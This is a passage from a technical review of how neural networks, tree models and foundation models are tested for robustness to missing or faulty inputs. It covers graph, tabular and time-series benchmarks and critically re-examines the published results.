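A curve can also be flat because the data make the test easy. Most studies of missing inputs in graphs use the same few datasets, such as Cora, a collection of 2,708 scientific papers linked by citations. The task is to sort the papers into seven topics. Each paper has 1,433 inputs, each of which is 1 if the paper contains a particular word and 0 if it doesn't, and 98.7% of them are 0.

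Ferrini and colleagues argue that such sparse data limit how much information deletion can destroy. They prove a bound for yes-or-no inputs under uniform deletion. Let n be the number of papers, d the number of inputs, μ the missing rate and s the expected share of zeros. Then the loss of mutual information between the inputs and the labels is at most

n · d · μ · h(s), where h(s) = −s ln s − (1 − s) ln(1 − s).

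The function h(s) is the entropy of one cell, which measures how uncertain its value is. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a fair coin flip has 0.69 nats. The proof has three steps:

1. Deletion can't destroy more information about the labels than there is uncertainty about the deleted values themselves.
2. The joint uncertainty about all the deleted values is at most the sum of the uncertainties of the single cells.
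3. Each cell is missing with probability μ, and replacing the cells' different entropies with the entropy at the average share of zeros can only raise the total.

For Cora, h(0.9873) is 0.0681, and multiplying by 1,433 gives 97.5, so the bound allows a loss of up to 97.5μ nats per paper. But a label with seven possible values carries at most ln 7 = 1.95 nats, and no deletion could destroy more than that. The bound reaches 1.95 nats at μ = 2%, so it adds no further constraint when more than 2% of the data is missing.

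Most of the slack comes from the first step, which counts all the information that deletion removes about a paper's vocabulary. Nearly all of that information is irrelevant to choosing among seven topics. Ferrini and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose in general. One of their conditions for it to be tight is that different inputs always lead to different labels, and seven topics are too few to give every possible set of words its own label.

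The bound also ranks the datasets in the wrong order. Five yes-or-no inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, have a combined entropy of 5 × 0.69 = 3.5 nats. The bound therefore implies that such a dataset is far safer from deletion than Cora, although it has no sparsity to protect it. Sparsity lowers the entropy of each cell, but Cora has so many cells that the total is still large. To guarantee a loss below 0.1 nats at 50% missing, the average paper could contain at most about 0.016 listed words, or one word per 60 papers, whereas Cora's papers contain about 18 each.

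Ferrini and colleagues say the theorem confirms that only extreme missing rates cause a meaningful loss on sparse data. The theorem doesn't establish this for Cora, so the claim about Cora depends on their measurements.

### Measured curves on sparse and dense data

The results show a sharp contrast. The table gives F1 scores under uniform deletion for a standard graph network that fills gaps with the input's mean. CiteSeer and PubMed are also collections of papers. Air contains measurements from 430 air-quality stations, which the network uses to predict whether fine-particle pollution is low, medium or high.

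| Dataset | Inputs | Zeros | 0% missing | 10% | 30% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 1,433 | 98.7% | 0.873 | 0.876 | 0.885 | 0.867 | 0.854 | 0.066 |
| CiteSeer | 3,703 | 99.2% | 0.704 | 0.705 | 0.696 | 0.695 | 0.696 | 0.539 |
| PubMed | 500 | 90.0% | 0.881 | 0.879 | 0.872 | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.327 |
| Synthetic | 5 | 0% | 0.982 | 0.902 | 0.808 | 0.745 | 0.638 | 0.367 |
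| Air | 7 | 16.2% | 0.922 | 0.891 | 0.837 | 0.805 | 0.677 | 0.384 |
| Electric | 5 | 20.0% | 0.929 | 0.864 | 0.780 | 0.693 | 0.522 | 0.282 |

With 80% of the data missing, the same method has a relative drop of 2% on Cora and 35% on Synthetic. Someone who tested only on Cora would wrongly attribute the small drop to the method rather than the dataset.

Flat curves also make it hard to tell methods apart. At 50% missing, the F1 scores of eight methods on Cora range from 0.831 to 0.882. On Electric, excluding GOODIE, they range from 0.626 to 0.922. The same methods already ranged from 0.861 to 0.963 on complete Electric data, so the spread roughly tripled.

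Besides having more zeros, the sparse datasets come from different fields than the others and have at least 70 times as many inputs. Ferrini and colleagues tested whether table size, rather than sparsity, could explain the flat curves by building versions of Synthetic with 20 and 50 inputs, and one with 50,000 points. Performance still fell steadily as values went missing, so a larger table doesn't by itself produce a flat curve.

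### Redundancy

Sparsity is probably not the direct cause either. Uniform deletion removes equal shares of a paper's ones and zeros. A typical paper in Cora keeps about nine of its 18 words at 50% missing, and three or four at 80%. The network can also use words from the papers it cites. A few words such as "neural" or "genetic" may be enough to identify the topic, and the rest mostly repeat the same evidence. At 99% missing, about five papers in six have no recorded words left.

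A simple model shows how redundancy among inputs shapes a degradation curve. Suppose the outcome is a quantity z with variance 1, and each input is z plus independent noise, also with variance 1. The best prediction from m remaining inputs has a squared error of 1/(1 + m).

| Share deleted | Inputs left of 100 | Best possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0.010 |
| 50% | 50 | 0.020 |
| 90% | 10 | 0.091 |
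| 99% | 1 | 0.500 |

The curve is almost flat at first and then steep, much like Cora's. With four inputs instead of 100, deleting half raises the error from 0.20 to 0.33. Every input in this model is dense, so redundancy can flatten a curve without sparsity.

Ferrini and colleagues tested this more directly by changing only the representation of the data. They trained an autoencoder to turn the seven inputs of each Air station into 256 learned numbers, called an embedding. They then deleted values uniformly from either the original inputs or the embedding, and trained a graph network on each. The F1 scores were:

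| Values missing | Original 7 inputs | 256-number embedding |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.930 | 0.922 |
| 50% | 0.767 | 0.905 |
| 70% | 0.736 | 0.896 |

Deleting half of the embedding lowered F1 less than deleting a tenth of the original inputs, which lowered it to 0.899. Deleting 70% leaves about two of the seven measurements but about 77 of the embedding's 256 numbers. If each number were a different linear combination of the measurements, any seven or so would be enough to recover all the measurements. The real embedding may not be linear, but its curve falls sharply only as the missing rate approaches 100%, as this would predict.

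This comparison gives the strongest evidence here that a flat curve can come from the data, because both columns use the same stations, labels and underlying measurements. It also shows that deleting some of the 256 numbers individually is an unrealistic test, since a broken sensor removes one of the seven measurements before the autoencoder runs, which would change all 256 numbers at once.

Text embeddings are often redundant too, but how redundant varies widely between models. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) kept only the first part of each embedding. Two models, gte-Qwen2 and SFR-2, performed almost as well at classification with eight numbers, 0.2% of the original length, as with the full embedding. E5-large lost about 13 points when cut to 12.5% of its original length. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) cites a finding by Takeshita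 and colleagues that randomly removing up to half of the numbers causes only minor losses in search and classification.

Redundant inputs help only if they are still available when one is lost. *When Missingness Follows the Graph* (2026) points out that a local failure in a sensor network can affect connected sensors together. The neural network then can't use a station's neighbors to fill in its missing readings, because theirs are missing too.

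### Redundant data can still defeat a frozen network

A frozen network's error can rise on data where the matched-gap curve is flat. In the model with 100 noisy inputs, the best predictor on complete data adds them all and divides by 101. If a tester replaces 50 of them with their mean of 0, the sum is about half as large as it should be. The squared error rises to (51/101)² + 50/101² = 0.26, while the best possible error with the remaining 50 inputs is 0.02.

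Split as before, the rise consists of 0.01 from information loss and 0.24 from excess loss. A network that averaged the inputs present, instead of summing all 100, would avoid nearly all of the rise. When a frozen network has a flat curve on redundant data, it has handled the placeholders well, although the missing inputs took away little information.

### The two ends of the curve

Nothing has been deleted at 0% injected missingness, so curves for different deletion schemes must start at the same score if they come from the same network. For GNNmim on Synthetic, the curves for four of Ferrini and colleagues' five schemes start at 0.983, but the curve for LD-MCAR, which deletes informative inputs more often, starts at 0.886. They chose the type of network layer separately for each scheme and picked a different one for LD-MCAR, which may explain the gap. Whatever the cause, differences between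 the LD-MCAR curve and the others can't be attributed to the deletions alone.

At 100% missingness, a model for ordinary tables receives the same empty record for every patient, so it must give everyone the same prediction and its AUROC must be 0.5. A higher score means information is leaking in, perhaps through an identifier or natural gaps the tester forgot to mask.

At the same end point, where the network has no inputs, the best prediction is the average risk. The best predictor is rarely known for real data. In the surgical data, 2.3% of patients died, so predicting the average risk gives a squared error of 0.023 × 0.977 = 0.022. If a network instead predicts a 40% risk for an empty record, its excess loss is (0.40 − 0.023)² = 0.14, which the tester can calculate without training a reference model. AUROC would not reveal this error, because it is 0.5 for any constant prediction.

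On graph data, the score with 100% of the inputs missing can be far above chance, because the links and the known labels remain. Yun and colleagues found that when at least 90% of the inputs are missing, methods that use only the graph's structure do better than graph networks that rely on the inputs. A method can therefore score well at the far end of the curve without using the inputs at all.

In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Feature Propagation in Learning on Graphs*, Rossi, Kenlay and colleagues (2021) filled in each missing input by repeatedly averaging over its neighbors. With 99% of the inputs missing, accuracy fell by only about 4% in relative terms, averaged over several standard datasets including Cora. They took this as evidence that the method is robust, but the small drop may owe as much to the links and labels as to the filled-in inputs. The choice of method still mattered,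 since two older methods lost 53% and 21% on average.

Ferrini and colleagues' results for the same method are less favorable. At 99% missing under uniform deletion, its F1 fell from 0.883 to 0.793 on PubMed and from 0.882 to 0.066 on Cora. Assigning every Cora paper to the most common topic gives an F1 of about 0.066 when averaged over the seven topics, so the network had probably stopped distinguishing between papers. At the same missing rate, GOODIE scored 0.776 and zero-filling scored 0.655. The remaining data was therefore enough for a much better result, and most of that final drop is excess loss.

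## What have tests on tabular data found?

A model for ordinary tables can't use links or neighbors' labels to compensate for missing inputs, so tests on tables show more directly how missing data affects networks. But some of the best-known results depend heavily on how the testers filled in the missing values and ranked the models.

### A layer that takes its weights from the mask

Abdelhack and colleagues ran their surgical tests to evaluate a new kind of network layer. An ordinary fully connected layer computes

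h_out = f(W · h_in + b),

where h_in is the list of inputs, f is a simple nonlinear function, and W and b are weights that stay fixed after training. The modulated layer computes its weights afresh for each record:

h_out = f(g_W(m) · h_in + g_b(m)).

Here g_W and g_b are the outputs of a second, small network, and m contains the missing indicators and the inputs. In the earlier example with two correlated inputs, this layer could give x₁ a weight of 1 when x₂ is present and 1.8 when x₂ is missing.

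The flexibility requires many more learned numbers. The first layer of the mortality network has 15 inputs and eight units, so it needs 128 weights and constants. The small network that produces them has more than 1,400 learned numbers of its own, which is a lot for a small dataset.

The surgical records covered three outcomes: death within 30 days, acute kidney injury (6.1% of 106,870 patients) and heart attack (0.9% of 111,888). The other two datasets were the 569 breast tumour records and OASIS, which has 373 records from a dementia study. Abdelhack and colleagues deleted 20% to 80% of the values at random, then the highest 20% to 80% of each input's values, then one to five whole inputs.

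Most of the competing models were networks of the same size that received filled-in data. The filling methods included hot-deck imputation, which copies a value from another record, and VAEAC, a variational autoencoder. Others were XGBoost, NeuMiss, networks with missing indicators, and GRAPE, which treats the table as a graph connecting records to inputs. These methods had the highest AUPRC, averaged over the deletion levels:

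| Outcome | Random deletion | Highest values deleted | Whole inputs removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days | VAEAC | Modulated layer | Modulated layer |
| Acute kidney injury | Modulated layer and VAEAC | Modulated layer | Modulated layer |
| Heart attack | Modulated layer | Modulated layer | Modulated layer |
| Breast tumour | Hot deck | GRAPE | Hot deck |
| Dementia | Modulated layer | XGBoost | Modulated layer |

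The modulated layer won or tied 10 of these 15 comparisons. On AUROC it won or tied only seven, and it never won on the breast tumours by either measure. Its lead is clearest when whole inputs are missing, the case most like a hospital not running a test. One cell is uncertain because the paper's text names VAEAC, rather than XGBoost, as the winner for dementia when the highest values are missing.

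Some of the wins may be due to chance. Abdelhack and colleagues chose the winners with t-tests on 1,000 bootstrap resamples of the test patients. The t-test treats each resample as independent evidence, even though they all draw on the same patients, so its standard errors are about √1,000 ≈ 32 times too small. Only about 200 patients in the heart attack test set had a heart attack, and the dementia test set has about 75 records.

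Removing whole inputs made GRAPE's performance collapse and stopped missForest from producing any output. A test with only scattered missing values would not have revealed either failure.

NeuMiss did worst of all the models. Abdelhack and colleagues call this surprising because NeuMiss also builds the mask into the network. It had come close to the best achievable score in Le Morvan and colleagues' simulations, but those used Gaussian inputs, a linear outcome and 100,000 records. The surgical outcomes are rare yes-or-no events, and which values are naturally missing depends on what doctors chose to measure. NeuMiss had also done poorly in an earlier simulation when the missing rate differed from the rate in training. Any of these differences could explain the result, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

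Abdelhack and colleagues also trained on complete data, using only the breast tumours. The modulated network's performance fell sharply only when they deleted about 60% of values at random, or 80% when they deleted the highest values. Adding a second copy of the training data with 20% of its values missing slowed the decline at high deletion rates.

This result is better than one might expect from a network whose indicators never varied in training. It is probably partly due to redundancy in the ten inputs, which include the radius, perimeter and area of cell nuclei, three measurements that nearly determine one another. But XGBoost and a network with ordinary indicators both did worse on the same data, so the modulated layer itself seems to help. The comparison left out hot-deck imputation and GRAPE, which had both beaten the modulated layer on the tumour data in the main test.

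The layer can use more than a yes-or-no mask. In data on 502,476 people from UK Biobank, a British health study, m also encoded the quality of a lung-function test as 0, 0.1 or 0.2, from best to worst, and a missing test as 1. The modulated network predicted chronic lung disease better than a network that received the same codes as extra inputs.

### An early test of thousands of input combinations

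Çallı, Murphy and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning with robustness to missing data*, tested a COVID-19 model on far more missing-data masks. The model predicted PCR results from 27 laboratory tests and a score that another network computed from a chest X-ray. They trained it on 640 patients from one Dutch hospital and tested it on 488 from another.

The test used 1,000 random combinations for each possible number of available inputs, or all of them where fewer exist. With 28 inputs, there are 28 ways to keep or lose one and 378 ways to keep or lose two. Adding 1,000 combinations for each size from 3 to 25, plus the one complete set, gives a total of 23,813.

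During training, each input to their network was hidden with probability 60%, and the network had to reconstruct the hidden values and predict the PCR result. On validation patients with many inputs deleted, its AUROC was 0.843, compared with 0.763 for the same design trained without deletions. On the test hospital's patients, its AUROC was 0.924 with all inputs and averaged 0.857 across all numbers of available inputs.

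Çallı and colleagues then chose two realistic sets of inputs: six that most hospitals in industrialized countries could measure, and seven for clinics with few resources. They compared models trained on all 28 inputs with models retrained on only the smaller set. The AUROC was:

| Model | Six inputs, trained on all | Six inputs, retrained | Seven inputs, trained on all | Seven inputs, retrained |
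|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their network | 0.909 | 0.901 | 0.919 | 0.912 |
| Same network without reconstruction | 0.901 | 0.908 | 0.906 | 0.910 |
| Autoencoder, trained in one step | 0.891 | 0.904 | 0.893 | 0.912 |
| Autoencoder, trained in two steps | 0.879 | 0.886 | 0.897 | 0.897 |
| Random forest | 0.875 | 0.887 | 0.883 | 0.894 |

Retraining improved the other models in seven of eight comparisons and tied in one, so the paper's conclusion that retraining has no advantage holds only for its own network. That network did at least as well as every retrained model, so this test shows no sign of excess loss in it.

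The claims of statistical significance are weaker than they look because the significance test counts copies of the same patient as different patients. For a given number of inputs, each patient appears in the masked test data up to 1,000 times. When all 28 inputs were used, each patient appeared only once, and the network was not significantly better than three of its competitors.

The data also contain a real missingness shift. At the training hospital, the blood-clotting marker D-dimer was missing for 80% of the patients who tested negative for COVID-19 and 97% of those who tested positive. At the test hospital, it was missing for 54% of the negative patients and 27% of the positive ones. A missing D-dimer therefore pointed toward COVID-19 at the training hospital and away from it at the test hospital. Procalcitonin, another blood test, shows the same reversal. A model that learned to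 use these gaps would have been misled at the test hospital even without any injected gaps.

### Small drops from poor starting points

TabFSBench compares more models on a wider range of tasks. Cheng and colleagues used twelve public datasets, four with yes-or-no outcomes, four with outcomes in several classes, and four with numerical outcomes. The datasets have 150 to 83,733 records and 4 to 54 inputs. The 24 models are three kinds of boosted trees, 18 neural networks, the language model Llama 3 8B, and two language models adapted to tables, TabLLM and UniPredict. All the tests remove whole inputs.

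On the yes-or-no tasks, relative drops and ranks in accuracy give very different pictures:

| Model | Drop, 20% of inputs removed | Drop, 80% removed | Rank, complete data | Rank, 20% removed | Rank, 80% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NODE | 0.9% | 10.9% | 22 | 23 | 14 |
| XGBoost | 7.6% | 32.8% | 3 | 13 | 24 |
| CatBoost | 3.5% | 23.8% | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| ModernNCA | 16.1% | 32.9% | 1 | 22 | 23 |
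| SAINT | 1.6% | 14.2% | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| UniPredict | 1.9% | 7.4% | 15 | 3 | 2 |

Cheng and colleagues find that models that perform better on complete data also tend to perform better after inputs are removed, but there are large exceptions. ModernNCA, which predicts from similar training records, falls from first place to 22nd at 20% removal. XGBoost, a decision-tree method, falls more slowly, from 3rd place to last. NODE, a neural network that imitates decision trees, has the smallest drop of all 24 models at 20% removal but ranks 23rd, while XGBoost drops eight times as much and ranks ten places higher. NODE overtakes XGBoost from 40% removal onward, so XGBoost's fall in the rankings isn't just an effect of the measure.

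The contrast is sharper for numerical outcomes. With 60% of the inputs removed, CatBoost's RMSE rises by 92%, more than any other model's, but is still the lowest. TabTransformer's RMSE rises by only 0.2%, but the model ranks 18th of 20. Even with every input removed, its RMSE rises by only 0.6%, so it can hardly have been using the inputs.

Something similar happened on the credit-risk dataset, where about 70% of the applicants are good risks. Five networks have an accuracy of exactly 0.695, both on the complete data and after any one of the 14 least relevant inputs is removed. They were almost certainly predicting "good" for everybody. SAINT is one of the five, which helps its ranking on the yes-or-no tasks, because a model that always gives the same answer loses no accuracy when an input is removed.

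### The inputs that matter most

Cheng and colleagues added up the correlations between the removed inputs and the outcome, and compared this sum with the drop in performance. Across all datasets, the two had a correlation of 0.74.

Part of this is automatic, since removing more inputs raises the sum and usually makes the model less accurate. The sum also doesn't account for redundancy. Suppose the outcome has variance 1 and every input is the outcome plus independent noise of variance 1, so that each input has a correlation of 0.71 with the outcome. Replacing two of four such inputs with their means raises a frozen linear model's squared error by 0.24. Replacing 50 of 100 raises it by 0.25, although the summed correlation is 25 times as large.

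Comparing removal orders gives cleaner evidence because it holds the number of removed inputs fixed. When Cheng and colleagues removed the least relevant inputs first, performance hardly changed at the start and sometimes improved.

Losing a single input can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. On a heart disease dataset with eleven inputs, CatBoost's accuracy was 0.879. Removing any one of the ten less relevant inputs left it at 0.844 or higher, but removing the most relevant one reduced it to 0.663. The original version of TabPFN, a transformer for tables, scored 0.817 without that input. The other ten inputs are therefore enough to reach an accuracy of at least 0.817, so at least 0.154 of CatBoost's 0.216 drop is excess loss, meaning loss that the missing information doesn't explain.

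The benchmark's retraining experiment supports the same conclusion. Cheng and colleagues trained models on data without the removed inputs, and these consistently did better than models trained on all the inputs. They call the retrained score an upper bound, though it is only an estimate of what is achievable. The gap still shows that some of the loss was avoidable.

### Mean filling and empty records

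TabFSBench fills every missing value with the mean or the most common category, so boosted trees cannot use their built-in handling of missing values. Otherwise, XGBoost would send missing values down its default branches, and CatBoost would treat them as lower than any observed value.

Mean filling helped the trees in this case. With five of the eleven heart inputs removed, XGBoost's accuracy was 0.673 with its own method for missing values and 0.720 with mean filling. CatBoost's was 0.733 with its own method and 0.747 with mean filling. The training data were complete, so XGBoost had no missing values from which to learn its default branches. In the grid by Lee and colleagues, XGBoost did much better when its training data also had gaps. TabFSBench therefore shows how poorly boosted trees cope when gaps first appear at test time, but it provides little evidence about trees trained on incomplete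 data.

The results at 100% removal need more caution. Every record then gets the same prediction, so accuracy on a yes-or-no outcome equals the share of whichever class the model predicts. On the credit data, a model would score 0.695 if it classifies the average record as "good" and 0.305 if it doesn't. Ranks at this level therefore reflect which class each model predicts, rather than how well it handles missing data. Yet the benchmark's overall ranking gives the 100% results the same weight as every other removal level.

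Some of the scores at 100% removal are impossible for a model that receives no inputs. On Nomao, a dataset of business listings with 118 inputs, five networks score 0.713 in accuracy, presumably the share of the larger class, but the three boosted-tree models score between 0.874 and 0.892. On Madelon, an artificial dataset, CatBoost falls to 0.547 at 90% removal and then rises to 0.841 at 100%. The trees must still have been receiving information about individual records, so their high scores on Nomao at lower removal levels are also in doubt.

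UniPredict and TabLLM have the best overall ranks, but only for classification, since neither can predict numerical outcomes. UniPredict was trained on many other datasets, and its training data may include some of the popular public ones used in the benchmark. The advantage also doesn't extend to every table. On Nomao, TabLLM's accuracy falls from 0.959 to 0.432 at 90% removal, far below the accuracy of always choosing the larger class.

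### Foundation models: gaps in the context or in the query

These benchmarks mostly cover models trained separately on each dataset. A tabular foundation model is instead trained once, usually on millions of synthetic tables. The user then gives it a table of labeled records (the context) and a record to predict (the query), and it makes the prediction in a single pass without further training. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), such models have replaced boosted trees as the strongest predictors on standard benchmarks of small and medium-sized tables.

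For these models the context plays the part of the training data, so a stress test has to say where the gaps are:

| Context | Query | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Incomplete | Whether the model can adjust to gaps that appear only in the new record |
| Incomplete | Complete | How much the model suffers from having less to learn from |
| Incomplete | Incomplete | Performance when new records are like the old ones |

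TabPFN-3's design shows why it matters where a value is deleted. The model pairs every cell with an indicator of whether it is missing, then summarizes each column using the context records. It compresses each record into one list of numbers, and the query's list draws on those of the context records. Deleting a value from the query therefore changes one prediction, while deleting a value from the context can change all of them. *Learning from Anonymized and Incomplete Tabular Data* (2026) mentions this kind of spillover in TabPFN, where errors in the data can also distort results for clean records.

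The performance of these models also depends heavily on the number of context examples, as *Closing the Context Gap* (2026) notes. If the context has four patients, deleting one glucose reading removes a quarter of the evidence about glucose. TabPFN-3 accepts up to a million records, and in a context that large, deleting one reading would make almost no difference.

The largest comparison from 2026 has gaps in both places. Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Nearly Optimal Bayesian Inference for Structural Missingness*, tested 50 combinations of models and imputation methods on 43 datasets with natural gaps. Their own model, PFN-Flow, is a relative of TabPFN that learned from synthetic tables in which one missing value can cause another, as when a non-smoker skips the question about cigarettes per day. The average AUROC was:

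| Model | 33 datasets, up to 10% missing | 10 datasets, over 10% missing |
|---|---|---|
| PFN-Flow | 0.869 | 0.817 |
| CatBoost, no imputation | 0.864 | 0.803 |
| TabPFN, no imputation | 0.855 | 0.799 |

TabPFN was slightly behind CatBoost in both groups. Using GRAPE to fill the gaps beforehand raised TabPFN's score on the emptier datasets by only 0.003. These differences are small compared with the variation between datasets, and even PFN-Flow had an average rank of only 17th out of 50 on the fuller ones. Since the context and the query had the same kinds of gaps, the results don't show what would happen if new records became less complete.

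In *Tabular LLMs for Interpretable Few-Shot Alzheimer's Disease Prediction with Multimodal Biomedical Data*, Kearney, Yang and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating the two. They adapted a language model to diagnose Alzheimer's disease from a context of four or eight patients, and compared it with TabPFN-2.5 and others. To test the effect of natural gaps, they grouped the scores by how much of the queried patient's data was missing, and left the context patients' own gaps in place. They report that their model's performance stayed stable. But patients with many gaps may differ from the rest in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a test that deletes values from the same patients would give.

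TabFSBench keeps the context complete and removes inputs only from the query, but the published results are for the original TabPFN. On the heart data with five inputs removed, TabPFN's accuracy was 0.741 when it handled the missing values itself and 0.803 when they were filled with means. That version had no missing-value indicators, so the result may not apply to TabPFN-3.

Other recent work can make models seem more robust to missing data than tests have shown. Hu and Ghelichi (2026), in *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, found that TabPFN stayed accurate when they added up to 508 useless inputs to a small table. They also varied correlated inputs, sample size and wrong labels, but none of their tests deletes values. *Towards Universal Tabular Embeddings* (2026) replaces missing values with −1 or 0 before TabPFN-2.5 receives them, so its results don't measure how the model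 itself handles missing values. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) lowers TabPFN v2's score for robustness to missing columns because of TabFSBench but doesn't do the same for TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, so a model can score higher just because nobody has tested it.

A fair test requires an estimate of the best achievable score after an input is removed, and foundation models greatly reduce the compute this takes. An ordinary network has to be retrained, whereas with a foundation model a tester can delete the column from the context as well as the query and run the model again. If the second score is higher, the model was failing to adjust to the gap in the query, and the difference estimates its excess loss.

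## What happens when sensors fail or whole inputs are absent?

In a table, a missing glucose reading is best replaced with an estimate from the patient's other tests, but in a time series the readings just before and after the gap are often a better guide. Sensors also fail in ways that are rare in tables. For example, a sensor may repeat an old reading for hours, or half of a network may stop reporting at once.

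### Scattered points and blocks

Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026), in *t0*, tested how gaps in time affect three foundation models for forecasting: Chronos-2, TiRex and their own t0-alpha. Like tabular foundation models, these models need no further training for new data. The twelve forecasting tasks used data recorded at intervals from 15 minutes to a month. Meyer and colleagues deleted between 10% and 75% of each history, either as scattered points or as contiguous blocks with the same total length, and gave all three models the same masks. The table shows how much each model's CRPS rose from its value on the history before deletion.

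| Share deleted | t0-alpha, scattered | t0-alpha, blocks | Chronos-2, scattered | Chronos-2, blocks | TiRex, scattered | TiRex, blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 3% | 7% | 3% | 11% | 2% |
| 25% | 18% | 15% | 11% | 6% | 22% | 7% |
| 50% | 31% | 28% | 18% | 11% | 32% | 17% |
| 75% | 56% | 42% | 27% | 22% | 50% | 36% |

Relative measures can make a model look better than it is if its error is already high, but that is unlikely to matter here because the three models' errors on the full benchmark are within 2% of each other. Chronos-2 also has the advantage of forecasting all the series in a dataset together, so information missing from one series may still be present in a related one. Meyer and colleagues say this explains part of its lead.

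Scattered gaps reduced every model's performance more than blocks did at every rate of missing data, which Meyer and colleagues had not expected. Scattered gaps should destroy less information, because a single missing point usually lies between two known ones and a straight line between them is often a good estimate, while a point in the middle of a long block has no known neighbors.

The likely explanation is how these models read their input. t0 cuts a series into patches of 32 time steps and turns each patch into one token. For each patch, it receives the 32 values, with zeros in the gaps, along with their positions and 32 indicators of which values are present. A history of 1,024 steps makes 32 patches. A single missing block covering 10% of the history touches four or five patches and leaves the rest complete. If the same share goes missing at random, each patch has a 0.9³², or about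 3%, chance of keeping all its values, so only about one patch stays complete.

A patch of 32 values has 2³² possible masks, more than four billion. Deleting a continuous block of values leaves mostly complete and empty patches, with partly filled ones only at the block's two ends. Scattered deletion gives almost every patch a different mask, and the network can have trained on very few of those masks.

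Training may widen the difference, since t0 and TiRex are both trained with runs of whole patches blanked out, which resemble blocks. But training can't be the whole explanation, because Chronos-2 shows the same difference, and its training, as Meyer and colleagues describe it, hides only the future part of each series. The position of the blocks could also matter. A long block that has to fit inside the history rarely covers the final time step, whereas scattered deletion at 75% removes it three times out of four.

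Some of the error that scattered gaps add is therefore probably excess loss. A tester could check this by filling the gaps by linear interpolation and rerunning the same frozen model. If the error falls, the model was failing to use information that was still in the history.

On a series of COVID-19 deaths, deleting 75% of the points at random multiplied t0's error by 6.5, TiRex's by 5.7 and Chronos-2's by 4.4. Meyer and colleagues argue that too little history survives to anchor a forecast. But in a separate test on the same dataset, t0 did 22% better with only the last 64 of the 182 points. Random deletion at 75% leaves about 46 points, not many fewer than 64. The model seems to need an unbroken recent stretch more than a large number of points.

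Cutting off old history also raised the error only slightly for other slow series. With only the last 64 points, the error rose by 3.7% on data recorded daily or less often, but by 42% on hourly data. Those 64 points cover nine weekly cycles in daily data but fewer than three daily cycles in hourly data.

### Faults that come without a warning

In the t0 experiment, an indicator marks every gap. A real sensor may instead get stuck and keep sending its last reading, which looks like a valid value. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) introduces SensorFault-Bench, a test for this fault and seven others.

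Six of the faults distort readings or their timing: a constant offset, a weakened signal, noise, a spike, and stretched or compressed time. The other two remove information:

- In StuckSensor, up to half of the continuous inputs freeze, each for a period of its own that can last for the whole history.
- In MissingData, every input loses the same stretch of time, up to about half of the history.

Windmann and colleagues fill the gaps in both cases by repeating the last value before the gap. The forecaster isn't told which values were filled in, so even MissingData tests hidden gaps. For each fault, they draw the severity at random between harmless and the strongest setting, and average the squared error over these draws. They don't corrupt the future values that the model must predict.

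They tested seven forecasters on four datasets. For each, they report the error on clean data, the error under the fault that increases that model's error the most, and the ratio of the two, which they call worst-scenario degradation. The largest dataset, Traffic, has hourly readings from 862 road sensors. The models receive 96 hours of history and forecast the next 96 for every sensor.

| Model | Clean error | Error under worst fault | Ratio |
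|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | 0.453 | 0.759 | 1.68 |
| ModernTCN | 0.575 | 0.728 | 1.27 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.602 | 1.150 | 1.91 |
| TSMixer | 0.631 | 0.814 | 1.29 |
| DLinear | 0.684 | 0.806 | 1.18 |
| GRU | 0.726 | 0.932 | 1.28 |
| Repeating the previous day | 1.270 | 1.537 | 1.21 |

PatchTST is the most accurate on clean data, DLinear degrades the least, and ModernTCN has the lowest error during its worst fault. The same models came first on these measures when Windmann and colleagues repeated the training twice with other random seeds. Repeating the previous day has the second-lowest degradation ratio, but is the least accurate with or without faults.

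Chronos-2 had the smallest losses in Meyer and colleagues' test, but here it has the largest ratio on Traffic and on ETTh1, a dataset of readings from an electricity transformer. StuckSensor was its worst fault on both datasets. The two studies use different data and error measures, so the comparison isn't exact, but the reversal could be because the faulty values aren't marked. A model can ignore missing values when an indicator marks the gap, whereas an unmarked frozen reading looks like evidence that traffic has stopped changing. Windmann and colleagues propose testing this explanation by giving Chronos-2 an explicit mask of the faulty values.

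Which fault does the most damage also depends on what the model has to predict. On the two datasets with a single target, air pollution in Beijing and the power output of a wind turbine, distorted values did the most damage, especially noise. On Traffic and ETTh1, where the model forecasts every input, lost information generally did more. Windmann and colleagues checked this within ETTh1 by having the models predict only the oil temperature instead of all seven inputs, still 96 hours ahead. For all seven models, the worst fault changed from lost information to distorted values. A plausible reason is that a frozen sensor does the most harm to forecasts of its own future readings. When only one of several inputs is the target, the frozen sensors are usually not the one being predicted.

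RevIN, a popular technique, subtracts each input's average over the history, divides by the standard deviation, and reverses both steps in the forecast. On Traffic, it lowered the clean error by an average of 0.063 but raised the worst-fault error by 0.071. The increase may be because a stuck sensor's frozen readings change the average and shrink the standard deviation, so RevIN applies the wrong level and scale to the whole forecast. t0 also rescales its inputs but leaves gaps out of the calculation, which is possible only because they are marked.

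Windmann and colleagues trained models on seven fault types that don't appear in the test, including short bursts of lost data. This helped a little on Traffic, lowering the ratio by 0.025 on average over five models. The ratio on Traffic also fell with both of the other random seeds, but the improvement varied a lot between models. On the two single-target datasets, the ratio fell with some seeds and rose with others.

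A single trained network can also be unrepresentative of its design. On the Beijing data, PatchTST had ratios of 1.38, 3.46 and 1.35 with three random seeds, while its clean error stayed between 0.330 and 0.338. The network with the ratio of 3.46 was unusually sensitive to spikes rather than gaps. A user could not have detected this from its clean error, and the same applies to sensitivity to gaps.

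### Failed detectors and the sensors that still work

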